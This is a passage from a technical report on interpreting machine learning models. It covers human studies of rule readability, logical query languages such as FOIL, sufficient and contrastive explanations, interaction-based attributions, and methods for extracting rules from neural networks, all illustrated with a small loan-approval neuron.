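Rules without time operators avoid these particular traps. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested decision sets, which are unordered collections of if-then rules. They wrote the rules by hand, about the food preferences and medical treatment of imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants did three tasks:

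- simulation, in which they predicted the system's recommendation for an alien
- verification, in which they checked whether a given recommendation was consistent with the rules
- a counterfactual task, in which they judged whether changing one fact about the alien would change the answer.

The simulation task directly tests simulatability. The researchers varied the number and length of the rules, the number of newly defined concepts, and how often the same condition appeared in different rules. New concepts affected performance more than repeated conditions did, across all three tasks and both subject areas. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), an earlier study of decision sets, found that almost any added complexity slowed people down, with extra lines and new concepts having a much larger effect than repetition.

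This complicates the advice to shorten a tree by giving it better predicates. A new predicate such as "income exceeds debts" can replace hundreds of branches, but the reader has to learn any concept she doesn't already know. Familiar concepts may take less effort. Lage and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Schmid and co-authors in which people sometimes made predictions faster with intermediate predicates they recognised.

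The arrangement of the rules seems to matter too. *Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017) reports a survey sent to 70 undergraduates, who used rule-based models to make predictions for two cases. Students were least accurate with a decision list and most accurate with two kinds of unordered rule set. The researchers suggest that the ordering made the list harder to understand, which is plausible because each line depends on those above it. However, each model came from a different algorithm, so the models differed in size as well as order. Students took less than half as long with the model from the paper's own method, which favours small models, as with those from two older methods.

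Lage and colleagues summarise two other comparisons. Lakkaraju and co-authors found in 2016 that people described parts of a model's behaviour faster and more accurately from decision sets than from rule lists. Huysmans and co-authors found in 2011 that people judging credit applications preferred decision tables, which list combinations of conditions and their outcomes, and were more accurate with them than with the other formats tested. But preferences vary with the setting, and users in a 1992 study of games preferred trees to tables.

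### One case or every case

The errors about "always" and "until" don't carry over to a rule such as "if a or (b and c), approve", which doesn't involve time, but checking every case is still difficult. A loan officer can easily apply this rule to the applicant in front of her. If her manager asks whether the policy could ever approve someone who has defaulted, though, she has to think of an applicant nobody has shown her, one with collateral and a past default. With more features, there are soon too many possible applicants to check.

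The studies of plain rules mostly asked people about a single case, while the MIT experiments asked about all possible cases, so it is hard to say how much of the gap in results comes from the logic and how much from the task. Greenman and colleagues provide a partial comparison, because they also asked people whether a given sequence of lights satisfied a formula. Only about 11% of the 728 answers showed a misconception, while the MIT participants got 55% of their answers wrong. This comparison exaggerates the effect of the task, since everyone in the LTL study had some training and chose between two answers instead of three. Still, it suggests that people can often apply a temporal formula to a single case, and that much of the difficulty lies in considering all possible cases.

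People also misread plain logic. Siu and colleagues cite a study in which students taking a course on Z, another specification language, interpreted logical implications correctly 79% of the time.

It would make sense to leave the exhaustive search to a computer. For a decision tree, an algorithm can quickly find an approved applicant with a past default, if one exists. The officer then only has to judge whether that approval is acceptable.

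Asking people whether they understand a rule is a poor substitute for testing them, as the MIT specialists' confidence showed. Hurley and colleagues cite a 2023 review of explainable AI experiments that found people performed very poorly even where they reported more understanding and trust.

Researchers also ask annotators to rate how plausible rules from knowledge graphs (databases of facts) are, which measures something different again. Many loan officers would find "if the applicant has a steady income and no past default, approve" more reasonable than "if the applicant has collateral, approve, even after a default". Both rules are sound for the loan neuron, but the first covers only two of its five approvals, while the second covers four. An officer who kept only the first rule because it seemed more reasonable would wrongly predict a refusal for three of the eight kinds of applicant.

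## How can interpretability questions be put in logical and relational form?

Before a computer can check every case for a question such as "could the policy ever approve a loan for someone who has defaulted?", someone has to write the question as a formula. Logicians evaluate formulas against a structure, which is a collection of objects and the relations among them. For example, "someone has two children" is true or false of a structure containing people and the relation "is parent of". Researchers can describe a trained model as a structure too. An explanation is then a formula that is true or false of the model, much as a query has a definite answer for a given database.

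The choice of objects and relations matters because a formula can only describe what the structure contains. If the structure contains only inputs and outputs, every explanation will be about the model's behaviour.

### A query language for models

*Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability* (Arenas, Baez and colleagues, 2021) introduces FOIL (first-order interpretability logic), a language for models with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output. Its objects are partial inputs, which give each feature the value 0, 1 or ⊥ (not specified). The loan neuron has 3³ = 27 partial inputs, and the eight complete ones are the applicants in the truth table. The partial input (1, ⊥, ⊥) stands for all four applicants with collateral.

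FOIL has two relations. Pos(x) is true if x is complete and the model's output for x is "yes". The relation x ⊆ y is true if y agrees with x wherever x specifies a value, so y may fill in some of x's blanks. For example, (1, ⊥, ⊥) ⊆ (1, 0, ⊥). The rest is ordinary logic, including ∃ ("there is"), ∀ ("for every"), ∧ ("and") and → ("if ... then").

The question about defaults becomes

∃x (Pos(x) ∧ (⊥, ⊥, 0) ⊆ x).

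In words, there is an approved applicant whose record is not clean. This is true of the loan neuron, which approves (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0).

A guarantee needs "for every". Let Full(y) mean that y has no blanks left, which FOIL can express as ∀z (y ⊆ z → y = z). Then

AllPos(x) = ∀y ((x ⊆ y ∧ Full(y)) → Pos(y))

means that the model approves however one fills in the blanks in x. AllPos(1, ⊥, ⊥) is true, which is another way of stating that "if a, approve" is sound. AllPos(⊥, 1, ⊥) is false because the neuron refuses (0, 1, 0).

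Arenas and colleagues also write a bias query that is true if changing only protected features, such as age or marital status, can reverse a decision. They note that this definition of bias misses many other forms of unfairness.

A correct answer to a FOIL query accurately describes the model's behaviour, but nothing else about the model. The three loan networks from the first section give the same outputs, so they have the same Pos relation, and every FOIL formula has the same truth value for all three. A FOIL query therefore can't reveal that one of them has a hidden neuron for "b and c".

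Some natural queries are hard to answer even for decision trees. Call an applicant stable if changing any one of her features leaves the decision the same. The query is

∃y (x ⊆ y ∧ Pos(y) ∧ Stable(y)),

or "is there a stable, approved applicant who fits the description x?" For the loan neuron the answer is yes if x is entirely blank, because (1, 1, 1) is stable. It is no for applicants with a past default, since the two whom the neuron approves would both lose the loan without collateral. Arenas and colleagues proved that answering this query for decision trees is NP-hard. Checking one given applicant is easy, since it takes one run of the tree for her and one for each change. The difficulty is finding such an applicant among exponentially many.

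They also found that queries using only "there is", or only "for every", take polynomial time on trees, but those using only "there is" can't express Full. If Full, AllPos and the corresponding relation for refusals are built into the language, some of the new queries are NP-hard for trees, while all of them take polynomial time for a single neuron. Finding the shortest guarantee was also easier for a neuron than for a tree.

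The researchers tested a prototype on 24 trees with up to 1,000 leaves and 350 features. Sixty random queries of the easier kind took 0.2 seconds on average and at most 2.5 seconds. The prototype also accepts numerical features. A tree that splits ages at 16 and 24 can't distinguish a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old, so for a query about people aged 18 or under, the program adds a split at 18 before it translates everything into yes-or-no features.

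### Reasons for a decision and ways to change it

The two questions that Darwiche separated, about what guarantees a decision and what would change it, have short formal definitions. Let F be the set of all features, v the input to explain, and κ(x) the model's decision on x. Marques-Silva gives them in roughly this form:

- A sufficient reason is a minimal set S such that ∀x (x agrees with v on S → κ(x) = κ(v)).
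- A contrastive explanation is a minimal set S such that ∃x (x agrees with v on F∖S ∧ κ(x) ≠ κ(v)).

Fixing the features in a sufficient reason guarantees the decision, while changing only the features in a contrastive explanation can reverse it. As before, "minimal" means no feature can be dropped from S.

Take the applicant (1, 1, 1), who has collateral, a steady income and a clean record.

| Features | Does fixing them guarantee approval? | Can changing only them lead to refusal? |
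| --- | --- | --- |
| none | no, see (0, 0, 0) | no |
| a | yes | no |
| b | no, see (0, 1, 0) | no |
| c | no, see (0, 0, 1) | no |
| a, b | yes | yes, to (0, 0, 1) |
| a, c | yes | yes, to (0, 1, 0) |
| b, c | yes | no |
| a, b, c | yes | yes, to (0, 0, 0) |

The sufficient reasons are the minimal sets with "yes" in the middle column, {a} and {b, c}. The contrastive explanations are the minimal sets with "yes" in the last column, {a, b} and {a, c}.

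Each family determines the other. A set that shares at least one feature with both {a, b} and {a, c} must contain either a or both b and c, so the minimal ones are {a} and {b, c}. Conversely, a set that shares at least one feature with both {a} and {b, c} must contain a and at least one of b and c, so the minimal ones are {a, b} and {a, c}. This relationship holds for every classifier. If a set of fixed features shares none with some contrastive explanation, all the features in that explanation are free to change, and the decision can flip. If fixing a set of features does not guarantee the decision, some input matches v on those features but gets a different decision. The features on which that input differs from v include a contrastive explanation that shares no features with the fixed set.

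The same definitions cover refusals. The neuron refuses the applicant (0, 0, 1), who has only a clean record. The sufficient reason for this refusal is {a, b}, the lack of both collateral and steady income. The contrastive explanations are {a} and {b}, so she could get the loan by obtaining either collateral or a steady income. Her record appears in neither kind of explanation, so it is irrelevant to this decision in Marques-Silva's sense.

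The feature-dropping algorithm that trims tree paths also finds sufficient reasons for other models, using a solver instead of following paths. Once the model is translated into constraints, the solver searches for an input that agrees with the features still fixed but gets a different decision. To test whether a can be freed for the loan neuron at (1, 1, 1), it looks for a value of a with 2a + 1 + 1 < 2. None exists, so a stays free. Freeing b as well gives 2a + b + 1 < 2, which a = b = 0 satisfies, so b has to be fixed again. The same happens with c, so the sufficient reason is {b, c}.

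The algorithm needs only one search per feature, but a single search can be very hard. SAT solvers, which look for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, can handle decision lists and random forests (collections of decision trees that vote). For other collections of trees, researchers have used related solvers that also handle arithmetic or satisfy as many constraints as possible. Neural networks are more difficult because each ReLU neuron outputs either zero or a positive number, so k neurons can have up to 2ᵏ combinations of states. In 2024, Marques-Silva still called medium-sized and large networks a challenge for these methods.

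One response is to consider only inputs within a chosen distance of v. Tools that search for adversarial examples, small changes to an input that alter the output, can then be used to find sufficient reasons, and Marques-Silva credits this approach with much better scaling on complex networks. The guarantee is weaker because it holds only within the chosen distance. If at most one feature of (1, 1, 1) may change, no such change reverses the approval, so the empty set is a sufficient reason. If two may change, the sufficient reasons are again {a} and {b, c}.

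Exact reasons can also be too long for people to use. Researchers have shortened them by requiring that a reason make the model's output highly probable instead of certain. If all eight applicants are equally likely, a steady income alone gives a 75% chance of approval.

A more basic objection is that "for every input" includes inputs that never occur. Suppose that every real applicant with a steady income also has a clean record. Among real applicants, the sufficient reasons for (1, 1, 1) are then {a} and {b}, and the only contrastive explanation is {a, b}. The usual reason, {b, c}, includes c unnecessarily, because every real applicant who satisfies b also satisfies c. Marques-Silva mentions a proposal to infer such constraints from data and apply them before computing explanations. This makes the explanation shorter, but only as reliable as the constraint. If someone with a steady income,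 a past default and no collateral does apply, the neuron will reject the application, even though steady income was listed as a sufficient reason for approval.

### Numbers for logical patterns

A sufficient reason doesn't show how much each feature contributed to an output. SHAP values, which are popular scores, are meant to do this using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Marques-Silva criticises them with a tree that outputs 1/2 whenever the first of its three features is 1. For one such input, the other two features can't affect the output, but their SHAP values are −0.0625 and −0.25, while the first feature's is 0. This happens because the method averages over cases in which the first feature is unknown, and in some of those the other two do affect the output. SHAP values therefore don't show which features guarantee the output,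 but a reader could easily take 0 to mean "irrelevant".

Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University divides the output among sets of features instead. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, mask features by replacing them with baseline values. Let v(L) be the output when only the features in L keep their real values. The AND interaction of a set S is

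I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|L|) v(L), summed over all L ⊆ S.

The formula takes the output with all the features in S present, subtracts the outputs with one of them masked, adds back the outputs with two masked, and so on. The result is the part of the output that requires every feature in S.

For the applicant (1, 1, 1), let masked features be 0, and count "approve" as 1 and "refuse" as 0. Then

- I(a) = v(a) − v(∅) = 1 − 0 = 1
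- I(b, c) = v(b, c) − v(b) − v(c) + v(∅) = 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1
- I(a, b, c) = v(a, b, c) − v(a, b) − v(a, c) − v(b, c) + v(a) + v(b) + v(c) − v(∅) = 1 − 3 + 1 − 0 = −1

and the remaining interactions are 0. To recover the output for any applicant, one adds up the terms whose features are all present. An applicant with only income and a clean record gets 1 from {b, c}. For (1, 1, 1) the total is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, where the −1 keeps the two routes to approval from counting twice. Dividing each term equally among its members gives the Shapley values with this baseline, 2/3 for collateral and 1/6 each for income and record.

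These numbers suggest the rule "a or (b and c)" but don't establish it, because Li and Zhang also define OR interactions, which count when at least one member of the set is present, and these reproduce the same outputs.

| Version | Non-zero terms | Matching formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AND | {a}: +1, {b, c}: +1, {a, b, c}: −1 | a or (b and c) |
| OR | {a, b}: +1, {a, c}: +1, {a, b, c}: −1 | (a or b) and (a or c) |

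The two formulas are equivalent. The sets of size one and two are the applicant's sufficient reasons in the AND version and her contrastive explanations in the OR version. Li and Zhang allow a mixture of AND and OR terms and choose the mixture whose terms have the smallest total absolute size. Here the total is 3 for either version, and no mixture has a smaller total, so the criterion does not determine which logic the neuron uses.

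Schnake, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Symbolic XAI*, instead assign a number, its relevance, to a whole logical query. They build queries from the presence of features, their absence, and "and", which together can express any logical combination. They point out that "and" and "or" alone cannot, because they cannot express "not". To compute the relevance, they break the network's output into terms for sets of features, for example with the AND formula above, and add up the terms for every set that makes the query true. They can also weight the terms, or obtain them by tracing relevance back through the network's layers instead of masking.

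With equal weights, "collateral" has relevance 0 for the applicant (1, 1, 1), because the terms for {a} and {a, b, c} cancel. This is correct in that she would get the loan without it. "Collateral and no steady income" has relevance 1, which shows that collateral would matter if her income were missing. The query "no collateral" also has relevance 1, because with these settings the relevance of a feature's absence is the model's output once that feature is masked. It doesn't mean that lacking collateral helps her.

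Schnake and colleagues applied the method to BERT, an older language model, trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. For "That was not bad", the combination of "not" and "bad" was highly relevant, but either word without the other was not. They also searched for the queries that best matched the model's terms on 36 sentences of the form "A but B", where the two parts express opposing sentiments. Most of the best queries combined words from B with the absence of words from A. This suggested that the model mainly uses what follows "but", so they tested it on 410 sentences with everything before "but" removed. Its accuracy fell only from 84.63% to 84.39%, a net difference of one sentence. The model could still have made mistakes on different sentences, so the test doesn't prove that each decision stayed the same, but it did check a prediction from the explanation that could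 have failed.

Their search considers only sets of up to four words, because the number of sets doubles with each additional word. For the same reason, *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (Zhang, Ren and Lou, 2026) uses only nine or ten variables per input, such as words or image patches. It covers image classifiers and language models of up to about 14 billion parameters. Depending on the model, an average of 10 to 79 of the roughly 2,000 possible interactions had a noticeable effect. The 100 largest interactions reproduced the outputs for all masked versions of an input almost perfectly (R² = 0.997, where 1 is a perfect fit).

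In *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared language models on the same prompts. Models that predicted the same next word shared many interactions, mostly those involving few words. The interactions they did not share tended to cancel one another, and the researchers suggest that these behave like noise.

### Why a decomposition is not yet a mechanism

Li and Zhang call a set of interactions faithful if it reproduces the output for every masked version of an input. In this report's terms, that is perfect fidelity on those inputs, and arithmetic guarantees it. Ten variables have 1,024 masked versions and 1,024 AND terms, so the formula rewrites one list of 1,024 numbers as another. It would work equally well for a table of random outputs. It would also work for "exclusive or", where the coefficients are +1 for each feature and −2 for the pair, although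 no part of the calculation resembles a logical step.

The finding that few interactions matter is more informative, because random outputs would not produce it. Zhang and colleagues trace it to two conditions. The average output should rise as more variables are unmasked, and the rise should be smooth. The loan neuron meets the first condition, with average outputs of 0, 1/3, 1 and 1 for zero, one, two and three unmasked features. Their bound on the number of interactions also depends on how much positive and negative terms cancel, which they measured rather than derived.

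The proof doesn't depend on the network's architecture. This makes the result general, but it also weakens the case for interpreting interactions as steps in a computation. If any system whose outputs meet the conditions has few interactions, finding few in a particular network reveals little about how it works inside.

Interactions also depend only on outputs, so the three loan networks have exactly the same interactions. The comparison between language models is limited in the same way, because two models with nearly the same scores on every masked prompt will have nearly the same interactions, whatever happens inside them. Lou and colleagues describe their result as evidence of similar internal inference patterns, but they measured similar behaviour on masked prompts. Cancellation is also not always noise. Lou and colleagues measure it by dividing the absolute value of the sum of all terms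 by the sum of their absolute values, so a result near 0 means almost complete cancellation. The loan neuron scores only 1/3, even though its −1 term is a necessary correction.

The numbers can also change with the baseline. Suppose the bank masks a feature by giving it the value of a typical applicant, who has a steady income but no collateral and no clean record. For (1, 1, 1), the AND terms are then +1 for {a}, +1 for {c} and −1 for {a, c}. Income no longer appears in the explanation, although the neuron hasn't changed. Masked text or images may also be unlike anything in the model's training data, so the objection about unrealistic inputs applies here too. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023), another paper from Zhang's group, warns that slight noise in the outputs may significantly change the extracted interactions, especially those among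 many variables. An interaction among ten variables adds and subtracts 1,024 outputs, so an error of 0.01 in each could shift the result by as much as about 10.

There is better evidence that interactions capture regular patterns in behaviour. Zhang and colleagues took face images labelled as showing glasses and listed the 100 most frequent interactions out of about 1,000 possible ones. On average, the list covered 83% of the noticeable interactions in an image. For models of motorbikes, a similar list covered 69%. This supports using interactions to summarise how a model responds to masking. To test whether the network computes a pattern as a step, researchers would have to change values inside it, as in causal abstraction. But Zhang and colleagues do not link their interactions to particular neurons. They hold that the whole network encodes them, so there is no specific internal value to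 change.

### Relations between a system and propositions

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) proposes explaining AI systems through a different kind of relation, called propositional attitudes. These are relations, such as belief or desire, between a system and a proposition, which is something true or false, such as "it is hot outside". One can write these relations in logical form. For example, Believes(system, p, 0.8) means that the system gives p a probability of 80%.

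He argues that finding the concepts active in a system isn't enough. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the proposition could be "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Knowing the proposition isn't enough either. A system might believe that a bank often denies loans to members of some group, or it might have this as a goal, and the difference matters to anyone checking the system for bias.

A rule about behaviour can be false of the model, whereas an attitude such as a belief belongs to the model and can be false of the world. The rule "if b and c, approve" is true of the loan neuron because of the neuron's outputs. Suppose a clerk has wrongly recorded an applicant as having no past default. The rule is still true, because the neuron still follows it. But if some internal state of the model represents that she has never defaulted, that state misrepresents her.

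Philosophers disagree about whether a system's behaviour is enough to establish which attitudes it has. Chalmers contrasts Donald Davidson, who in the 1970s tried to work out a person's beliefs and desires from behaviour, with David Lewis, who started from all the physical facts. The three loan networks should have the same attitudes, if they have any, on Davidson's approach, but they could have different ones on Lewis's.

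Chalmers follows Lewis in allowing internal facts, and he describes two kinds of evidence about what an internal state represents: information, or what the state correlates with, and use, or what the state causes later. The hidden neuron in the second loan network provides both kinds, because it is active exactly when an applicant has both a steady income and a clean record, and its activity leads to approval. If its connection to the output were cut, it would provide only evidence from information.

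Chalmers defines generalised attitudes, which don't require a mind, so they can apply to such a small network whether or not AI systems have minds. In this sense even a thermostat represents the current temperature and has a target temperature as its goal. He thinks that something like goals and models of the world will remain useful for explaining why a system acts as it does. He accepts that researchers may need to refine the categories of belief and desire, which critics might say are wrong for systems so unlike people.

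His long-term aim is "thought logging", a running record of a system's most important attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a judgment that a certain queen move will probably win, and then the goal of making that move. An ideal log would also record which attitudes led to which others.

Some experiments provide parts of such a log. Researchers often use a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from a network's activations. Chalmers describes a 2023 experiment by Kenneth Li and co-authors on a network trained to play the board game Othello. Their probes could read from its activations whether a given square held a black piece. When the researchers altered the activations to represent a white piece there, the network chose moves that suited the altered board, which is evidence that it uses this information as well as containing it. In 2024,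 Feng and co-authors came closer to relational statements. Their probes identified names and countries separately, then determined which belonged together, producing propositions such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy).

These methods find only the kinds of proposition that researchers look for. To train a probe, researchers also need to know which propositions are true, which is easy for an Othello board but much harder for most of what a language model deals with. Goals are harder still, because a goal needn't match any fact about the world that researchers could use for training.

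## How are rules extracted from an ordinary trained network?

Methods for extracting rules from a neural network differ mainly in how much of the network they look at. El Mekkaoui and colleagues sort them into three families, following a taxonomy from the 1990s:

- Decompositional methods read the network's weights. They work out rules for each neuron, then combine these into rules that link the network's inputs to its outputs.
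- Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box. They give it inputs, record its answers, and learn rules or a tree from them.
- Eclectic methods combine the two, for example by recording what each neuron does on a set of examples and learning rules from those records.

Most of the basic techniques date from the 1990s. Interest then fell, possibly because neural networks had become less popular, and has recently returned. *Symbols and Neurons*, a July 2026 survey by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, reviewed 273 studies that use symbols to explain or constrain deep networks. Of these, 79 extract rules, trees or similar descriptions from a trained network. The number of extraction studies has levelled off since 2020, while more researchers build logic into the training or the network itself.

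Stan and his co-authors define post-hoc extraction as a procedure that leaves the network unchanged and returns statements with a clear meaning, whose predictions need only approximate the network's on the inputs of interest. Exact rules exist for many networks, but there are often far too many to read.

### Reading the weights

The early system KBANN translates rules into weights. Training changes those weights, so its designers wanted a way to extract the revised rules. Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik developed a method called SUBSET, which searches each neuron's inputs for combinations that are enough to activate it.

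For example, the neuron from Shi and colleagues outputs 1 when 1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C is at least 0.52. C has a negative weight, so the condition that favors an output of 1 is "not C". For each combination of conditions, the search assumes that the remaining inputs take the values that make the sum as low as possible.

1. No single condition is enough. With A alone, for instance, the sum can be as low as 1.15 − 1.05 = 0.10.
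2. Every pair is enough. The sum is at least 1.05 for "A and B", 1.15 for "A and not C", and 0.95 for "B and not C".
3. All three conditions together are also enough, but they add nothing, because any two already guarantee the output.

The three pairs give three rules, which are sound and complete for this neuron. Together they are equivalent to a single rule, "if at least 2 of {A, B, not C} hold, output 1". This is an M-of-N rule, which requires at least M of N listed conditions to hold.

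The M-of-N form shortens the rules much more when a neuron has more inputs. Suppose a neuron has 20 equal weights and fires when at least 10 inputs are on. It has one minimal conjunction for every way of choosing 10 inputs from 20, or 184,756 in total. A computer can list them quickly, but there are too many for a person to read. The single M-of-N rule "at least 10 of these 20" describes the neuron just as exactly.

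Additional layers make the problem worse. If an output neuron fires only when two such neurons both fire, each with its own 20 inputs, then a rule written in terms of the inputs takes 184,756² conjunctions, or about 34 billion. Keeping the hidden neurons as named steps reduces this to three short rules, but then the reader has to know what each hidden neuron stands for.

Real weights are rarely equal, so Towell and Shavlik's MofN method (1993) groups similar weights and replaces each one with its group's average. In the example above, the sizes 1.15, 0.95 and 1.05 average 1.05. The neuron then fires when 1.05 times the number of true conditions among A, B and "not C" is at least 1.57, so at least two of them must be true. The averaging happens to change none of the eight outputs.

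Grouping weights too broadly can change the neuron's decisions. Treating the loan neuron's weights of 2, 1 and 1 as one group would produce "at least 2 of {a, b, c}", which wrongly refuses an applicant who has only collateral. Putting the 2 in its own group produces the correct rules, "1 of {a}" and "2 of {b, c}".

MofN also deletes groups of weights that have little influence and retrains the network to compensate. Geng, Xu and colleagues (2025) say in *Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks* that the method reduces the complexity of the search from exponential to roughly cubic. But the rules describe the pruned and retrained network, so the method does not meet the condition that extraction leave the network unchanged.

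Most of these older methods also treat a hidden neuron as either on or off. That works reasonably well for sigmoid neurons, whose output lies between 0 and 1, often close to one end. But a ReLU neuron can output any number from 0 upwards, and the next layer uses the exact value.

### Learning from the network's answers

Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN, which produced the heart-disease tree with 94.1% fidelity, grows a decision tree from the network's labels without using its weights. It can get a label for any input by running the network on it.

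1. It collects a set of inputs and asks the network for its decision on each.
2. It picks the test that best separates the network's "yes" answers from its "no" answers. The test may be an M-of-N condition.
3. For each branch, it generates further inputs that meet the conditions so far and asks the network about those.
4. It next extends the branch where the tree has most to gain in fidelity, which depends on how many inputs arrive there and how often the tree gets them wrong. It stops when the tree reaches a size limit.

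With the loan neuron as the oracle, the tree could first test for collateral, since the neuron approves everyone who has it. TREPAN would then query the neuron on more applicants without collateral and find that "2 of {b, c}" perfectly separates those it approves from those it rejects. The finished tree would have two tests and match the neuron exactly.

Generating inputs matters because ordinary tree learning runs out of data. If 200 training examples split evenly at each question, only about 12 are left on each branch after four questions. TREPAN can generate as many more as it needs. It still tests only a sample of the possible inputs, so a larger network may behave differently on the rest.

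A tree meant to describe a network should be trained on the network's predictions rather than the true labels. Al Iqbal (2011), in *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks*, asks why anyone would learn a tree from an imperfect network when they could learn one from the original data, which is a fair question if the goal is an accurate tree. In one later comparison, on a survey about contraception, a tree trained on a network's labels agreed with the network on 93.6% of test cases, compared with 82.0% for a tree trained on the true labels. On nursery admissions there was no difference, probably because the network was almost always right.

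A pedagogical method can only make claims about behaviour, so TREPAN could not tell the three loan networks apart.

Al Iqbal's method, HERETIC, is eclectic. It runs the training examples through the network, records every neuron's inputs and output, and trains a small decision tree for each neuron. It then turns the trees into rules, substitutes the hidden neurons' rules into the output neuron's rules, and simplifies the result with a standard logic program. For the second loan network, the hidden neuron's tree gives "b and c", the output neuron's tree gives "a or hidden", and substitution gives "a or (b and c)".

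HERETIC's rules describe individual neurons, but only their behavior on the training data. If every applicant with a steady income in that data also had a clean record, the hidden neuron's tree could test "b" alone. Substitution would then give the unsound rule "if a or b, approve". HERETIC also requires a network trained with an unusually steep activation function, so that neurons are nearly always close to 0 or 1. This excludes most networks that others have already trained.

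### Exact rules for a small network

Decompositional extraction can be exact even with ReLU neurons. Lal and Mithal (2022), in *NN2Rules*, illustrate this with a network that judges whether a tomato is ripe from its colour (red or yellow) and its size (small, medium or big). Let r be 1 if the tomato is red and s be 1 if it is medium or big. The two hidden neurons simplify to

n₁ = max(0, 3r + s − 3)

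n₂ = max(0, r + s − 1)

and the network answers "ripe" when n₁ + n₂ − 1 is at least 0. For a red tomato both neurons equal s, so the condition becomes 2s − 1 ≥ 0, which holds only if the tomato is medium or big. For a yellow one both neurons are 0 and the condition fails. The network therefore computes "red and (medium or big)".

NN2Rules does this for larger networks. It divides the inputs into regions where each ReLU neuron is either off or equal to a single weighted sum of the inputs. It passes these sums to the next layer, divides the regions again where necessary, and continues until each region has one answer. It uses no sampling, so the full list of rules agrees with the network on every possible input. The inputs must be categorical, so numbers such as age have to be sorted into ranges before training.

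To keep the work manageable, every rule must mention the features in a fixed order. Combining two lists of n rules then yields at most 2n rules instead of n². The drawback is that short rules get split into several longer ones. For the loan neuron, the order "collateral, income, record" gives two rules for approval. The order "income, record, collateral" gives four, because "if collateral, approve" has to be replaced by rules that mention income and record first.

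Lal and Mithal tested the method on four public datasets, using networks with two hidden layers of six and three neurons. They also made a shorter list for each network with only the rules that applied to at least one training example. The counts below are for rules that lead to the positive answer, such as a high income or an acceptable car.

| Dataset | Possible inputs | Rules, full list | Rules, short list | Fidelity of short list | Its fidelity where the network is wrong |
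| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult income | 108,864 | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| Contraception | 18,432 | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| Nursery | 12,960 | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| Cars | 1,728 | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% |

The full lists have 100% fidelity, but the one for adult income needs 12,802 rules to describe when a network with only 277 weights and biases predicts a high income. A table of every distinct high-income case in the training data would have been shorter, at 1,793 entries, although it wouldn't cover new cases. The list is long partly because the order of features is fixed, so a better method might find a shorter exact list.

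The short lists match the network well overall, but much less well on the cases it gets wrong. For nursery admissions, Lal and Mithal dropped only 38 of 280 rules. Overall fidelity stayed at 98.5%, but on the network's errors it fell to about half. The dropped rules cover inputs that never came up in training, which is where a network is likely to go wrong. The exact figures are unreliable because the network made few errors (the percentages for cars are consistent with a test set containing only 13). Still, they cast doubt on the paper's conclusion that the lists can be "safely pruned", at least for anyone who wants the rules for debugging.

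A simplified version of TREPAN, which used only the training inputs, had an overall fidelity of 93.6% to 98.4% on these datasets. On the cars dataset, its fidelity was slightly higher than the short list's, but it matched only 38.5% of the network's errors.

NN2Rules reads every weight and produces intermediate lists that describe the network's computation, giving exactly when each neuron is active and what it outputs. The final list contains only inputs and outputs, so it describes only the network's behaviour, although it does so with perfect fidelity.

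### How simple can rules for a deep network be?

Networks in ordinary use have far more than nine neurons. In *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020) tried extracting M-of-N rules from image classifiers, one layer at a time, to find out how accurate a rule for a neuron could be at each level of complexity.

For each neuron they chose a cutoff above which it counts as "on", and did the same for its inputs. They ranked the inputs by the size of their weights and tried every rule of the form "at least M of the top N". The chosen rule is the one that minimises

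error + β × complexity,

where error is the share of examples on which the rule and the neuron disagree, and a larger β favours simpler rules. One neuron in the first layer of a clothing classifier got a "5 of 13" rule with a low β, "3 of 4" with a moderate one, and a single condition with a high one. The last had about five times the error of the first.

Complexity here depends on the rule's length after it is expanded into ordinary conjunctions, M × C(N, M), where C(N, M) is the number of ways to choose M conditions from N. The researchers take the logarithm of this length and scale it so that the longest possible rule scores 1. By this measure, "10 of 20" is as complex as any rule with 20 inputs can be, although it is short to state. The measure suits a reader who has to check every combination, but it overstates the difficulty if the reader only has to count how many conditions hold.

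Rule extraction worked poorly on the hidden layers of networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. Even the most complex rules made errors, and simpler rules made more. The third layer, where each neuron has many inputs, gave the worst results in two of the three networks. Odense and d'Avila Garcez suspect that many of these inputs individually matter too little to be included in a rule but have a considerable effect together. They conclude that rule extraction may be impossible as a general method for explaining a network's internal logic. They acknowledge that their search might have missed better rules, but on small networks a program that searches a wider class of rules did only about three percentage points better at similar complexity.

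Rules were much easier to extract from the final layer. For three classifiers, of faces, digits and clothing, simple rules matched the output neurons on 98.7% to 99.9% of examples. These figures are less impressive than they sound, because if a digit classifier's output neuron is on for about one image in ten, the rule "never on" is already right about 90% of the time. In a digit network whose earlier layers had learned to reconstruct images instead of classifying them, no rule for the final layer was accurate at any complexity, according to the paper's results section, though the abstract is more positive.

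How closely extracted rules match a network can depend heavily on the inputs. Odense and d'Avila Garcez tested their rules on 1,000 digit images altered to fool the network, which misclassified all of them. The most accurate final-layer rules classified 376 correctly. They suggest that the rules could help defend against such attacks, which may be true, but the rules fail as a description of the network because they disagreed with it on at least 376 of these images, after agreeing almost perfectly on ordinary ones. Stan and colleagues warn that rules may need to be extracted again when the inputs change, and that compact rule sets miss edge cases while larger ones become unreadable.

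### Rules from patterns of activity

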